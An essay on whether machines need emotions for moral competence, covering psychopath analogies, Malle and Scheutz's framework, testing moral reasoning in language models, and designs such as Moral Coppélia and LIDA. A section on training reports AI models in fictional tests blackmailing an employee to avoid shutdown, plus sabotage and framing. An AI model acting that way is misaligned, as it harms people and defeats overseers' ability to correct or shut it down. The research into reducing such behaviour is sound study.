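A machine can still do harm without being selfish. Nerantzi finds it useful to compare AI with successful psychopaths, who are more often found in boardrooms than in prisons, because both can be "amoral calculators", good at achieving goals and without any moral emotion to restrain them. She grants that an AI pursues goals that somebody else assigned. But even without greed or spite, a machine whose only goal is to win at chess has a reason to blackmail its opponent if that would work, because its goal leaves out everything else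 people care about. An engineer could respond by adding emotions, but could also change the goal or forbid blackmail.

A machine could be worse than a psychopath in one respect. In *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*, a University of Southern California article, Crable notes that human sociopaths at least fear what might happen to themselves, whereas AI does not fear pain or death. The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, a co-author of the Koenigs study, wants to give machines a similar concern for themselves. He and Kingson Man propose that a machine monitor variables representing its own "health" and try to keep them in balance. Bad actions would upset the balance and good ones would restore it, so the machine would treat harm to others as harm to itself.

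This proposal could make the analogy with psychopaths more accurate. According to *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* in Science News, a machine with a sense of its own vulnerability should act to reduce threats to its existence. If engineers gave a machine that sense but failed to connect its health to people's welfare, it would protect itself and not care about anyone else. A machine with no stake in its own survival wouldn't pose that problem.

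Language models complicate the comparison further because they don't simply follow rules. They learn from human writing, much of it about selfish people. Crable describes research by Roshni Lulla, a doctoral student in psychology, who found it easy to get chatbots to adopt psychopathic or narcissistic personas. The chatbots often became darker than she had asked, but when she asked for an especially caring personality, the result was closer to neutral. A chatbot can therefore *act* selfishly even if it has no selfish desires, and the difference may not matter much to the person it is manipulating.

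### The Andersons' case against machine emotions

Susan and Michael Anderson accept that robots would lack feelings and think this is an advantage. In their section of the paper by Poulsen and colleagues, they argue that people often behave unethically because their feelings carry them away, and that a robot would do better to follow an ethical principle than to be subject to "the whims of emotion". But people's feelings matter morally, they say, so a robot has to recognise them and respond properly. The Andersons also think it wrong to trick vulnerable people into believing that a robot has feelings for them.

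This answers part of the worry about psychopaths. Someone who frightens a patient because he can't recognize or doesn't consider her fear needs to pay attention to it, but he doesn't need to feel it, just as a doctor can treat a panic attack without having one. The Andersons also don't want a robot to follow its rules blindly. They give the example of a robot childminder that pushes a child to the ground to keep him from running in front of a car. A robot that felt distress at hurting him might hesitate.

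Recognising fear isn't enough, because the robot also has to know how much the fear matters. The Andersons use a principle to decide this. But their earlier program learned to rank conflicting duties from example cases that people had already judged. If those people used their emotions to judge the cases, as sentimentalists would expect, the principle is partly based on those emotions. The robot could then do without emotions of its own only because it relied on theirs, and it might struggle with a kind of case that nobody had judged.

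Calling emotions "whims" also understates what they do. Damasio's patient Elliot became emotionally numb after a brain tumour and the operation to remove it. Nerantzi recounts that he struggled with decisions as trivial as choosing a doctor's appointment, and Damasio came to think that Elliot could no longer give different values to different options. But an engineer can give a machine those values directly, so a machine without emotions needn't be as indecisive as Elliot. His case shows that making decisions requires some way of valuing options, and in humans emotion seems to do much of that valuing.

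### What could a functional emotion supply?

Whether a machine needs emotion depends partly on what the emotion is for. Nerantzi gives the example of a hiker who sees a bear. The hiker judges it dangerous, her heart speeds up, her face changes, she wants to run, and her attention narrows to ways of escaping. She also *feels* afraid. A functional emotion could copy most of this, including the judgment, the narrowed attention and the tendency to act, without the feeling.

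People may need emotions to *learn* morality. The patients in the Koenigs study suffered their brain damage as adults, after they had learned the usual norms. *The neurobiology of moral sense* reports that damage to this and neighbouring regions before age 16 can lead to severe antisocial behaviour and repeated failure to correct it. The damage affects foresight as well as emotion, so the loss of emotion may not be the only cause. Emotion could help people learn through guilt, which The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* describes as partly a mechanism for correcting errors: criticism makes us feel bad, and we revise how we see the situation in which we chose wrongly. The article proposes a "machine guilt" with the same function.

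A functional emotion could probably play this role, but other training signals can too. Developers already train language models on people's ratings of their answers. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) point out in *Artificial Emotion* that a model trained this way learns which comforting phrases get high ratings, but not whether they comforted anybody. To fix this, developers would need better information about how people fared, which they would not get by calling the training signal guilt.

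Emotions also help people notice what matters. The hiker ignores the beautiful trees, and a nurse who feels uneasy about a patient may look again before she can say why. Here a functional emotion looks more useful, because a machine in a busy ward can't examine everything equally. Li and colleagues describe systems that use emotion-like signals to direct attention, decide which memories to keep and reorder goals. Such a signal could make a care robot stop its routine when a patient looks frightened, but it would have to respond to the right things. People can fail to sympathize with those who are far away or unappealing, and a machine that copied human emotions too faithfully would overlook them too.

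Psychopaths seem to fall short most clearly in being *moved to act*. This was also central to Hume's argument, which held that reason can't produce action without a desire or feeling. In a machine, a goal can take the place of that desire or feeling. A robot programmed to reduce patients' distress will act when it detects that a patient is distressed, whether or not it has a variable called compassion. A functional emotion might still help by making some goals more urgent than others as the situation changes. Hume's argument gives engineers a reason to choose the machine's goals carefully, but it doesn't show that the machine must feel anything.

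Emotion's remaining role is in making someone a *responsible agent*, a person whom others can fairly blame. Nerantzi sets out two sides of this debate, which began with psychopaths. One side holds that blame exposes people to resentment and indignation, and that it is unfair to blame those who can't appreciate moral reasons. Many philosophers on this side think that appreciating moral reasons requires emotion, so they excuse psychopaths. Carissa Véliz argues similarly that an AI that cannot feel doesn't know what it is to be harmed, and so can't respond to other people's interests as a moral agent would.

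On the other side, philosophers influenced by T. M. Scanlon hold psychopaths responsible because psychopaths can reason about what they do. A man who sees nothing wrong with injuring me has still taken the view that my injury doesn't count, and I can blame him for that. If the ability to reason were enough for responsibility, machines wouldn't need emotions to be responsible either. Defenders of this view might still refuse to blame a machine, for instance because it can't choose its own goals or isn't conscious.

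A functional emotion wouldn't satisfy Véliz, since the machine still wouldn't feel anything, and it would be unnecessary for someone who thinks rationality is enough. It would matter more to someone who thinks the purpose of blame is to change future behaviour, because blame could change the machine's behaviour by triggering guilt. But a family whose child has died because of a machine's decision may want more from it than an assurance that it will act differently.

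## What abilities would make a machine morally competent?

In *When Will People Regard Robots as Morally Competent Social Partners?* (2015), Malle and Scheutz divide moral competence into five elements: a system of norms, a moral vocabulary, moral cognition and affect, moral decision and action, and moral communication. They list the capacities that ordinary people expect of one another, and think people will expect at least some of these from social robots. They don't claim to have found what "true" moral competence is.

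Malle and Scheutz's framework is partly a theory of acceptance. They predict that people will treat a robot as a moral agent, with some rights and obligations and as a fair target of blame, if it seems to have a system of norms and at least one of the other four elements. This is a proposal, not an experimental result, but it gives designers a more specific goal than "emotional and cognitive competence".

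### One request, five elements

Suppose a scan shows that a hospital patient has advanced cancer. His daughter asks the care robot on his ward to hide this from him. That evening he asks the robot what the scan showed.

The robot first needs norms. According to Malle and Scheutz, human norms depend heavily on context and change as people observe what others expect and punish. They also form hierarchies in which concrete rules ("don't eat with your fingers") serve broader principles ("be polite to the elderly"), which serve abstract values such as respect, and their order of importance shifts with the situation. A robot without norms would comply with the daughter's request as readily as with a request to close the curtains. A robot whose single rigid norm was honesty might announce the diagnosis in front of the man in the next bed. To do better, a robot has to know that patients are normally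 entitled to their own results, that doctors normally deliver bad news, and that a shared ward is a poor place to do so.

It also needs a vocabulary to represent these norms and talk about them. Malle and Scheutz sort moral words into three groups, which cover norms and people's qualities, violations and violators, and responses to a violation, such as blaming or forgiving. A robot without this vocabulary might store a rule against false statements, but it couldn't distinguish lying from keeping a confidence, and it wouldn't understand the patient if he later accused it of deceiving him. In 2015, Malle and Scheutz suggested starting with a structured set of keywords, but language models have since largely solved the problem of giving a robot this vocabulary.

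Moral cognition means noticing that someone has violated a norm and judging that person. Blame depends on what the person caused, what they intended, and what they could have done instead. In one of Malle and Scheutz's examples, Sharon takes a T-shirt out of a shop without paying. About 75% of people judge this to be intentional. It looks like deliberate theft if we learn that she was homeless and needed a shirt, but like a mistake if we learn that she forgot to take it off in the fitting room. Similarly, the patient's daughter may want to delay the news until her brother arrives, or until her father has signed a new will. A robot that couldn't tell these motives apart might treat a loving daughter as an abuser, or help a greedy daughter.

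Affect belongs to the same element, but Malle and Scheutz give it a small role. They find no compelling evidence that moral judgment requires emotion, and think a robot could do without emotion if it responded to a violation's severity, its causes and the intentions behind it. The judgments of the patients with prefrontal damage fit this view on most questions, but not on some of the hardest dilemmas.

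A robot could judge the daughter correctly and still do the wrong thing itself if it can't make reasoned choices. It might explain why deceiving patients is wrong and then falsely tell the patient that his scan was clear. Young children can often spot a violation before they can take the norm into account in their own plans. Malle and Scheutz say that a reasoned choice involves representing the problem, searching for relevant information, weighing values and probabilities, and settling on an action while staying ready to revise it. The care robot might check whether the patient has ever said how much he wants to know, and ask the doctor to come that evening.

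Malle and Scheutz question whether this step requires empathy in the sense of feeling others' pain, as some people think. A person can feel someone's pain and still act immorally, they argue, and if a robot reduced people's pain by carefully considering their circumstances and emotional states, few people would insist that it wasn't acting morally. The robot may still have to show that it cares, but people recognise caring largely from behaviour, such as paying attention to someone, giving him priority and helping him. A robot that fetched the doctor and stayed with the patient until she came would therefore go some way towards showing that it cares.

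"Few people would insist" is a guess about public opinion, and the lower ratings for an unfeeling Colonel Jones are some evidence against it. However, Bigman and Gray didn't describe him as treating people just as well despite his lack of feeling. People may dislike unfeeling deciders mainly because they expect bad treatment from them. If so, visibly good treatment could resolve the objection.

Finally, the robot has to talk about what it has done. Malle and Scheutz think the most important social function of morality is to regulate people's behaviour, which people do by criticising, justifying and excusing. If the robot delayed its answer on purpose, it should give its reasons, for instance that the doctor could answer questions about treatment and it couldn't. If it left the scan visible on its screen by accident, it should give the cause and say what it could have done to prevent this.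 It also needs some tact with the daughter, because people regard robots as low in status and may not welcome criticism from one. A robot that couldn't explain itself might make a good decision and still lose the patient's trust once he learned that it had known for hours.

In this framework, emotion matters most in communication. Malle and Scheutz imagine a robot remarking that a man "deserves a significant amount of blame" for hitting a child in the face. The judgment is correct, but the cold delivery could upset people, who expect members of their community to condemn such an act with appropriate concern or outrage. They might even see the coldness as a moral failing. So a robot may have to express its judgments with suitable intensity, although it wouldn't need to feel outrage or use anything like it to reach them.

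A machine can have some elements of moral competence without the others, and different jobs require different ones. A system that checks suppliers for forced labour has to know the norms and detect violations, but it has little need to be able to console people. This may partly explain why people were fairly comfortable with the ethics checker Evalu8.

### Right answers and right reasons

A machine might seem to have all five elements without having them. The care robot might give the patient an honest, gentle and well-explained answer only because it had learned from many similar conversations that such answers get good ratings. It might then lie to the next patient because that patient's daughter phrased her request differently.

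Haas and colleagues, a group from Google DeepMind and several universities, proposed a stricter standard in *Nature* in 2026. According to UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of co-author Joshua May's university, the standard is based on a distinction between moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate outputs for whatever reason, and moral competence, which is producing them because of the morally relevant considerations. Malle and Scheutz use "moral competence" more loosely, to mean the ability to deal adequately with moral tasks.

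The difference matters in practice because nobody can test a machine on every case it will meet. A model that allocates donated organs correctly in a hundred trials may have responded to medical need, or to something that correlated with need in those trials. Haas and colleagues think competence is likely to be the best evidence of reliable performance at scale. They also expect public trust to depend on showing how and why a model responds as it does, so their standard bears on acceptance too.

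They describe three difficulties in testing for moral competence. One is imitation without understanding, which they call the facsimile problem. Language models are trained on the famous moral dilemmas and the commentary about them, so their sensible answers may be borrowed, like those of Aharoni's offenders. The proposed remedy is to write new questions that can't have been in a model's training data and whose obvious answers are wrong. UAB Reporter mentions a case involving artificial insemination in which a father becomes his own half-brother. A model that matched this to the nearest familiar taboo might call it incest, although artificial insemination involves no sex between relatives.

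Testers also have to ask the same question in several ways. In one study that Haas and colleagues cite, models sometimes gave opposite answers to identical questions depending on whether they had to choose from a list or reply briefly in their own words. A question's format is morally irrelevant, so a competent model's verdict shouldn't depend on it.

The second difficulty is that many considerations interact, which Haas and colleagues call moral multidimensionality. Lying to a spouse is usually wrong but usually fine when planning a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. They suggest test questions with interchangeable details, some morally relevant and some not. Testers could tell the care robot in one version of the question that the patient has always wanted to hear everything, and in another that he has asked the doctors to talk only to his daughter. The robot's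 answer should change between these versions, but not if the only difference is the color of the daughter's coat.

The third difficulty is reasonable moral disagreement, which better test questions cannot remove. In some places families customarily hear a grave diagnosis before the patient does, and people there may see the daughter's request as ordinary kindness. Haas and colleagues suggest that a global effort to develop culturally specific tests may be necessary. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) instead proposes measuring a model's competence by structural conditions, not by comparison with people, before anyone decides which values the model should have.

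None of these tests measures whether the machine feels anything. Some philosophers would want more, and *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a stronger sense of moral competence that requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others. According to the overview, current language models lack this stronger competence. May does not think current systems are morally competent even in the weaker sense of responding to the right reasons, but he thinks future ones might be.

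A machine can also meet one standard and fail the other. A robot that charmingly imitates moral competence could satisfy everyone on the ward but fail Haas and colleagues' tests. A blunt robot that responded to all the right considerations could pass those tests but fail as a communicator in Malle and Scheutz's sense. People would probably accept the imitator more readily, although the blunt robot would be safer.

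### What researchers have been testing

*Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the moral competence of language models. Most of the papers tested performance.

| What the evaluation did | Papers (of 69) |
|---|---|
| Asked for a moral verdict | 68 |
| Compared verdicts with a reference answer | 52 |
| Asked for a justification | 33 |
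| Checked whether verdicts were consistent | 28 |
| Assessed the quality of the reasoning | 27 |
| Tested how models weigh morally relevant features | 23 |
| Tested whether models know when they need more information | 3 |
| Supplied raw information instead of a prepared case | 1 |
| Checked whether the justification really produced the verdict | 0 |

The last row shows the most serious gap for anyone who cares about competence in Haas and colleagues' sense. A model can write an excellent justification for a verdict it reached in some other way, as people do, according to Haidt. No method used in the 69 papers could have detected this.

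Snoswell and colleagues are most concerned about prepared cases. Whoever writes a moral dilemma has already removed the irrelevant facts and chosen words such as "steal" or "save" that show what is at stake. They compare this to doing 99% of the work for the model and then testing it on the remaining 1%. The care robot would hear the daughter's request among meal orders, television noise and a question about parking, with nothing to mark it as a moral problem. Snoswell and colleagues call the ability to pick out the facts that matter *moral sensitivity*.

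They also object to scoring models against a single correct answer, since reasonable people disagree about most complicated moral questions. They would rather test whether a model is reasonable, meaning that its verdicts fall within an acceptable range, it can justify them, it treats similar cases alike, and its mistakes are understandable. People can predict and plan around such a model even when they disagree with it. This may be why Myers and Everett's participants trusted the erratic adviser least.

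How competent a model looks therefore depends partly on the test. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* notes that benchmarks across the field define moral competence differently and so reach different conclusions about the same abilities. Some newer benchmarks, such as *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025), evaluate the process of moral reasoning as well as its outcome.

### Finding the facts that matter

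Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, tried to test moral sensitivity directly. (Snoswell and Lazar were among them, so the survey and the experiments come from the same group.) They asked six language models and some ordinary people to respond to short moral stories in five stages: identify the morally relevant features, weight them, say why each matters, reach an overall judgment, and name any further information they would want. Members of the public then compared responses in pairs and chose the better one at each stage.

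The researchers turned these choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which is also useful for ranking chess players. Each respondent *i* gets a score *β*, and the chance that *i* beats *j* is

P(*i* beats *j*) = e^*βi* / (e^*βi* + e^*βj*)

The human responses have a score of 0, so a model with a score of 0.33 would beat them about 58% of the time, and one with a score of −0.35 about 41% of the time.

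The first experiment used 12 stories from published research, and 590 people judged the responses. No model did reliably worse than the humans at any stage. Four of the six models were better than the humans at identifying relevant features, and GPT-4o scored highest at 0.33. The comparison favored the humans, because the researchers picked the best of four to six human responses to each story but used the first response from each model.

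The second experiment used 12 unpublished stories, with morally loaded language removed and the relevant facts mixed with irrelevant ones. This time 586 people judged. Three models were reliably worse than the humans at identifying the relevant features: Claude 3.7 Sonnet (−0.35), Gemini 1.5 Flash (−0.21) and DeepSeek's model (−0.14). Claude and Gemini were also worse at weighting them. The other three models did about as well as the humans, and no model differed reliably from the humans in giving reasons or reaching a conclusion. Gemini was better than the humans at identifying what further information it needed.

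So some of the models could reason adequately about the features they found, but were worse at finding them. Kilov and colleagues conclude that prepared stories exaggerate models' moral competence. That seems plausible, but the second set of stories was new as well as cluttered. The models may have done better on the first set because those stories were in their training data, not because irrelevant details made the second set harder. The two experiments also used different judges, mostly North American in the first and mostly British in the second.

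Professional philosophers took part in the second experiment and did no better than the other humans at any stage. Perhaps training in moral philosophy doesn't help with everyday dilemmas. But members of the public may also not recognise better moral reasoning, or may have responded partly to style. If so, the scores measure something closer to acceptance than to competence.

The six models date from 2024 and early 2025 and are several generations old by late 2026, so the experiments are better evidence about how to test moral sensitivity than about how much current models have.

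### Does it help to teach a machine the reasons?

If competence means responding to the right considerations, a machine trained only to copy good behaviour may not acquire it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran some relevant experiments after finding that Claude 4 models, like other companies' models, sometimes behaved very badly in fictional tests. In one test, an AI reads in a company's emails that an employee called Kyle is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. The AI can use the affair to blackmail him.

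Models that chose blackmail may have recognized the problem. In one example, the model wrote that using the affair could count as blackmail, called this an ethical grey area, and went ahead because shutdown would prevent it from pursuing its goal. In Malle and Scheutz's terms, it had the vocabulary and at least some of the moral cognition, but the norm did not control its decision. This looks a little like Cima and colleagues' description of psychopaths as knowing what is right but not caring.

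Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, compared ways of training an AI not to misbehave. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptation in situations much like those used to test it. Its average rate of misbehaviour in tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime fell only from 22% to 15%. Training on examples in which the AI also reasoned about its values and obligations lowered the rate to about 3%, and a larger set of these examples lowered it to about 1%.

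The researchers also tried training examples in which a user, rather than the AI, faced a difficult ethical problem, such as whether to break a rule to achieve something worthwhile, and the AI gave thoughtful advice. These examples worked about as well as the larger set in which the AI itself was tempted, with roughly one twenty-eighth as much text, and they improved behaviour more on a separate, broader assessment. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on situations resembling the tests, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved more often than later models in situations unlike its training.

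The advice had to be good for the training to reduce misbehaviour. Before training, Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should think and behave. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped this step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%, so talking about ethics with users achieved very little by itself.

These results suggest that teaching reasons works better than drilling cases, but they don't isolate the effect of reasons. Rewriting the advice probably changed its recommendations and tone as well as its arguments. The researchers got the reasoning about values in the temptation examples by telling the model to be transparent and to leave final decisions to humans, so those examples may have taught deference as much as ethical understanding. The tests also covered only a few kinds of misconduct.

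Kutasov and colleagues also found that training on texts about the constitution, together with fiction about well-behaved AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in one experiment. Adding about 12,000 stories that narrated a character's inner life, including how it handled self-criticism and stayed calm in difficult conversations, reduced misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. This might suggest that emotional skills help a model behave well, but the researchers don't know whether the psychological content mattered or whether any stories about kind and ethical AIs would have had the same effect.

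Other evidence is less encouraging. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that training a model on documents about well-behaved AIs gave it about the same scores on realistic chat and agent tests as training it on documents about badly behaved ones. This suggests that the method is not robust, although OpenAI used different documents and a different model, so the result is not a failed repetition of Anthropic's experiment. Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey (2026) warned in *Interpretability team priorities update*, written for a team at Anthropic, that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often affect it only in narrow contexts.

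Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which makes competence harder to check. A model could therefore decide what to tell the patient for reasons that don't appear in its explanation. Lindsey's team is working on methods that examine a model's internal activity directly. If these work, they could help answer the question in the last row of Snoswell and colleagues' table.

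### How much of what people miss is emotional?

Most of the ways the care robot could fail its patient are cognitive. It might miss the moral question raised by the daughter's request, misjudge her motives, state the right principle without acting on it, or act well without being able to say why. A simulated emotion would not directly fix any of these failures, although something like worry could help the robot notice that the request needs attention.

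If the robot doesn't notice that the patient is terrified, the failure is harder to classify. The robot lacks emotional competence, but as the Andersons would point out, it could notice his terror without sharing it. Its clearest emotional failure is delivering the news in a flat voice.

Malle and Scheutz's framework therefore suggests that the abilities people find missing in machines are mostly cognitive. People's doubts about the AI doctor in the euthanasia studies also suggest this, while Bigman and Gray's results suggest a larger role for feeling. But HealthComp and CompNet never showed that they had detected anyone's fear or grief. Participants may have treated the ability to feel as a sign that a decision-maker would detect such emotions. If so, people could come to accept a machine that visibly detected them, even if it didn't seem to feel.

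Comparing two versions of the care robot would help distinguish these possibilities. One would notice that the patient was frightened, fetch the doctor and explain its decision in a flat voice. The other would sound deeply concerned but miss his fear and misread his daughter. If patients and their families preferred the first, "cold" would mostly be a complaint about inattention and poor explanation. If they preferred the second, the complaint would be about feeling, or at least the appearance of it.

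## How have emotions been built into machines that make moral decisions?

Engineers have mostly given moral machines functional emotions, meaning numbers inside the program that rise or fall and change what the machine does. Designs differ in where these numbers enter the decision. In Moral Coppélia, the emotion is one term in a sum used to compare the options. In a design called LIDA, feelings also influence which facts the machine considers. Roboticist Ronald Arkin's group designed a military robot in which a variable called guilt makes weapons unavailable after the robot has done unexpected harm.

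### Moral Coppélia before it had emotions

Matthijs Pontier, Johan Hoorn and colleagues built Moral Coppélia in stages between 2012 and 2014. The earliest version has no emotions. It treats principles of medical ethics as goals, and scores each action by how well it serves them:

Morality(action) = Σ (belief that the action serves the goal × weight of the goal)

The sum runs over all the goals. Each belief ranges from −1 (the action works fully against the goal) to 1 (the action fully serves it). Pontier and Hoorn used three goals: respecting the patient's autonomy (weight 1), not harming him (non-maleficence, 0.74), and doing him good (beneficence, 0.52). The 2014 version adds justice, which ranks below the other three.

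For the man who refuses an antibiotic out of irrational fear, trying again to persuade him gets −0.5 for autonomy and 1 for each of the other goals. Its total score is (−0.5 × 1) + (1 × 0.74) + (1 × 0.52) = 0.76. Accepting his refusal scores −0.76, so the program tries again, as the ethicists Buchanan and Brock recommend.

The formula gives the wrong answer for the religious man. Trying again still scores 0.76, but accepting his refusal scores only −0.26, even though it fully respects his autonomy. Pontier and Hoorn therefore added a rule that gives 2 extra points to any action that fully respects autonomy. With this rule, the program's answers match the ethicists' in all six cases that Pontier and Hoorn tried.

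| Why the patient refuses | What treatment offers | Try again | Accept | Ethicists' verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrational fear | Probably saves his life | 0.76 | −0.76 | Try again |
| Religious beliefs | Probably saves his life | 0.76 | 1.74 | Accept |
| Religious beliefs | Prevents complications, probably mild | 0.13 | 2.37 | Accept |
| False rumours about the drug | Relieves some symptoms | −0.24 | 0.24 | Accept |
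| Denies that he has cancer | A few more months of life | 0.13 | −0.13 | Try again |
| Resignation, probably from depression | Removes a growth that has made him an outcast | 0.02 | −0.02 | Try again |

(These scores follow from the weights above. The published ones differ by up to 0.04, presumably because of rounding.)

Better weights would not have made the extra rule unnecessary, because no positive weights can get both the religious man's life-or-death case and the cancer patient's case right. The first requires the weights for non-maleficence and beneficence to add up to less than three quarters of the weight for autonomy, while the second requires them to add up to more than the weight for autonomy. The Andersons and a colleague had already objected that fixed weights can't capture how moral duties relate to each other, and Pontier and Hoorn accept that this case needed something more.

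The last case is also very close. If the weight for beneficence were 0.49 instead of 0.52, the program would leave the patient with his growth. The researchers took the *order* of the weights from a consensus in medical ethics, but that consensus doesn't specify their exact values.

The later version looks more closely at what makes a choice autonomous. Pontier and colleagues distinguish negative autonomy, which is freedom from interference by others, from positive autonomy, which is the ability to make a considered choice:

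Autonomy = positive autonomy × negative autonomy

Positive autonomy = information × cognitive functioning × reflection

All of these run from 0 to 1. Because the program multiplies them, a patient who knows nothing about his treatment has no positive autonomy, however carefully he reflects. Negative autonomy is a weighted sum of privacy, mental integrity and physical integrity, so someone who loses some privacy can still have a good deal of negative autonomy.

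This allows the program to justify some coercion. Suppose an addict refuses rehab. With made-up scores of 0.9 for information, 0.5 for cognitive functioning and 0.4 for reflection, his positive autonomy is 0.18. Even if nobody interferes with him, his autonomy can't be higher than that. Rehab would restrict his freedom for a few months, but if it raised his cognitive functioning to 0.9 and his reflection to 0.8, his positive autonomy would reach about 0.65. In simulations of real cases, the program's decisions matched those of Dutch medical courts, which sometimes put a patient's long-term ability to choose ahead of his immediate freedom from interference.

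### Adding an emotional term

Pontier and colleagues then connected this moral reasoner to Silicon Coppélia, an earlier program that simulates emotions. The combined program considers how each action is likely to make it "feel". It starts with a belief about how much of an emotion the action will produce, and mixes this with the current level of the emotion:

Expected emotion = (1 − *p*) × believed effect of the action + *p* × current emotion

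Here *p* is persistence, the share of the current emotion that carries over. In an example from Pontier and colleagues, an agent believes that shoplifting leads to an excitement level of 0.6. If its excitement is now 0.2 and *p* is 0.25, its expected excitement is (0.75 × 0.6) + (0.25 × 0.2) = 0.5.

The program also has a desired level for each emotion. It works out how far each expected emotion would be from its desired level, and subtracts a weighted sum of these gaps from 1:

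Expected emotional state = 1 − Σ (weight of the emotion × gap between desired and expected level)

If excitement were the only emotion and the agent's desired level were 0.7, the gap would be 0.2 and the expected emotional state would be 0.8. A high score means the agent's expected emotions are close to its desired ones.

The program then combines the morality score, the expected emotional state, and the expected utility of the action, which is how well the action serves the agent's own goals.

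Expected satisfaction = *w*₁ × morality + *w*₂ × utility + *w*₃ × emotional state

It chooses the action with the highest expected satisfaction.

The trolley and footbridge dilemmas show what the emotional term does. The numbers in this table are illustrative and are not the researchers' own. The morality scores favour saving the five by the same amount in both dilemmas, and the utility scores favour neither option. Only the emotion scores differ. Pushing a man off a bridge feels much worse than pulling a switch, and refusing to push him feels slightly better than leaving the switch alone.

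| Action | Morality | Utility | Emotion | Total with weights 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | Total with weights 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull the switch | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | **0.54** | **0.56** |
| Leave the switch alone | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| Push the man | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.38 | **0.48** |
| Don't push him | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | **0.42** | 0.34 |

With the first set of weights, the program pulls the switch but doesn't push the man, which is the usual human pattern. With the second set, which gives emotion less weight and morality more, it does both. If the weight for utility stays at 0.2, the program pushes the man once the weight for morality passes about 0.44, so whoever sets the weights is making a large part of the moral decision.

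The formula also doesn't explain why pushing feels worse, because someone has to supply the emotion scores. Pontier and colleagues think it feels worse because the man on the bridge is standing next to you, while the people on the track are far away. They compare this to a nurse who has to choose between feeding five patients and helping one who needs the toilet. She might feed the five, but not if the one patient were her young daughter.

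This is probably a fair description of how people feel, but it is an odd model for a care robot. A hospital would not want its robot to neglect five patients because it had become attached to a sixth. In this program, emotion is separate from the morality score and can outweigh it. If the score is right, emotion can only make the robot's choices worse. If the score is wrong, as many people would say it is about the footbridge, emotion might correct it, but a better account of why pushing is wrong might also correct it.

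Pontier and Hoorn seem to have seen this problem. They wrote in 2012 that moral reasoning should always take precedence in a system that supports medical decisions. They thought a companion robot might give morality a little less weight, and that a morally perfect character might be boring in entertainment. So part of the case for the emotional term was that it would make machines better company.

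### Does matching people's choices make a machine moral?

The most ambitious test of the full program concerned criminal choices. Researchers asked 153 participants how likely they would be to make a criminal choice in each of four scenarios, how risky the choice seemed and how bad it made them feel. Participants also completed a personality measure of honesty and humility. Pontier and colleagues then built a simulated counterpart of each participant. The more honest and humble the participant, the more weight morality had in the counterpart's decisions. Perceived risk served as the utility term and bad feelings as the emotional term.

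The researchers adjusted the program's settings to fit half of the participants, then used those settings to predict the other half's choices. The full program predicted those choices better than versions that used only morality, only utility or only emotion. Because the second half's answers had not influenced the settings, this is reasonable evidence that all three help to explain what people say they would do.

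Matching human choices shows that a program is realistic, but it isn't evidence that the program makes good moral decisions. A perfect simulation of a dishonest man would commit his crimes. Realism is useful in a model of offenders but not in a machine that looks after patients. Adding emotion made this program better at predicting wrongdoing, which doesn't suggest that adding emotion would make a robot behave better.

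The tests that compared the program's decisions with those of ethicists and judges are more relevant to moral quality, because ethicists and judges were at least trying to decide well. But the six medical cases tested only the version without emotions, and Pontier and colleagues attribute the program's agreement with the courts to the way it handles autonomy. The results therefore give little reason to think that the emotional term improves moral decisions.

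Pontier and colleagues also hope that a robot with this program could talk people out of crimes, partly because people would find it likeable and see it as a friend. The robot would need to understand why its owner was tempted, and the simulation might help with that. But it would have to use the simulation only to predict its owner's choices, and use a different method to make its own choices.

### LIDA: feelings that decide what gets attention

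In Moral Coppélia, emotion comes in after someone has listed the options and scored them. Wallach and colleagues described a design in 2010 in which feelings come in much earlier. LIDA is a general model of human thinking, and its designers argue that many moral decisions need no special moral machinery. It builds on the psychologist Bernard Baars's global workspace theory, which holds that many unconscious processes compete for attention and that the winner's information becomes available to all the others. (Wallach and colleagues call this information "conscious", but only in the sense that it does the job of consciousness.)

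LIDA works in short cycles that overlap. Wallach and colleagues estimate that people go through five to ten such cycles every second. A care robot that used LIDA would respond to the frightened patient roughly like this:

1. It picks up simple features from its sensors, such as a raised voice and a hand pushing away a cup.
2. It recognises what these add up to: a man, a pill, a refusal, signs of fear. Some of the items it recognises are feelings of its own, such as distress at seeing him frightened. Each feeling is either positive or negative, and has a strength that changes with the situation.
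3. It combines all this with relevant memories into a model of what is going on. Feelings help to bring memories back, perhaps of another patient who panicked.
4. Small programs pick out parts of the model and compete to have them noticed. One of them might put forward the man's fear, and another the fact that the next patient's medicine is late. A strong feeling gives its part of the model a better chance of winning.
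5. The winning part goes out to the whole system, where it activates actions that suit it. If the fear wins, asking the man what is wrong becomes more likely than repeating the instructions.
6. The robot picks one action, carries it out and starts again.

Feelings also affect how much the robot learns from each cycle and how it carries out an action, much as an angry person squeezes a soda can too hard. Feelings are LIDA's only source of motivation, so if they were all zero, the robot would have no reason to do one thing rather than another.

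This uses functional emotion for what it seems best suited to do, which is help a machine notice what matters. But the robot would notice the man's fear only if its designers had given it a program that detects fear and a strong enough feeling to go with it. Wallach and colleagues say that designers still have to develop programs that respond to morally relevant information, including people's faces and voices.

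Harder choices take many cycles. Wallach and colleagues imagine an employee who wants to copy Photoshop, which his company has paid for, onto his home computer. One small program proposes copying it, which starts a timer. Another objects that this would be stealing, which stops the timer. A third supports the proposal because he would use the software for work, which restarts the timer. If the timer runs out before another program objects, he copies the software.

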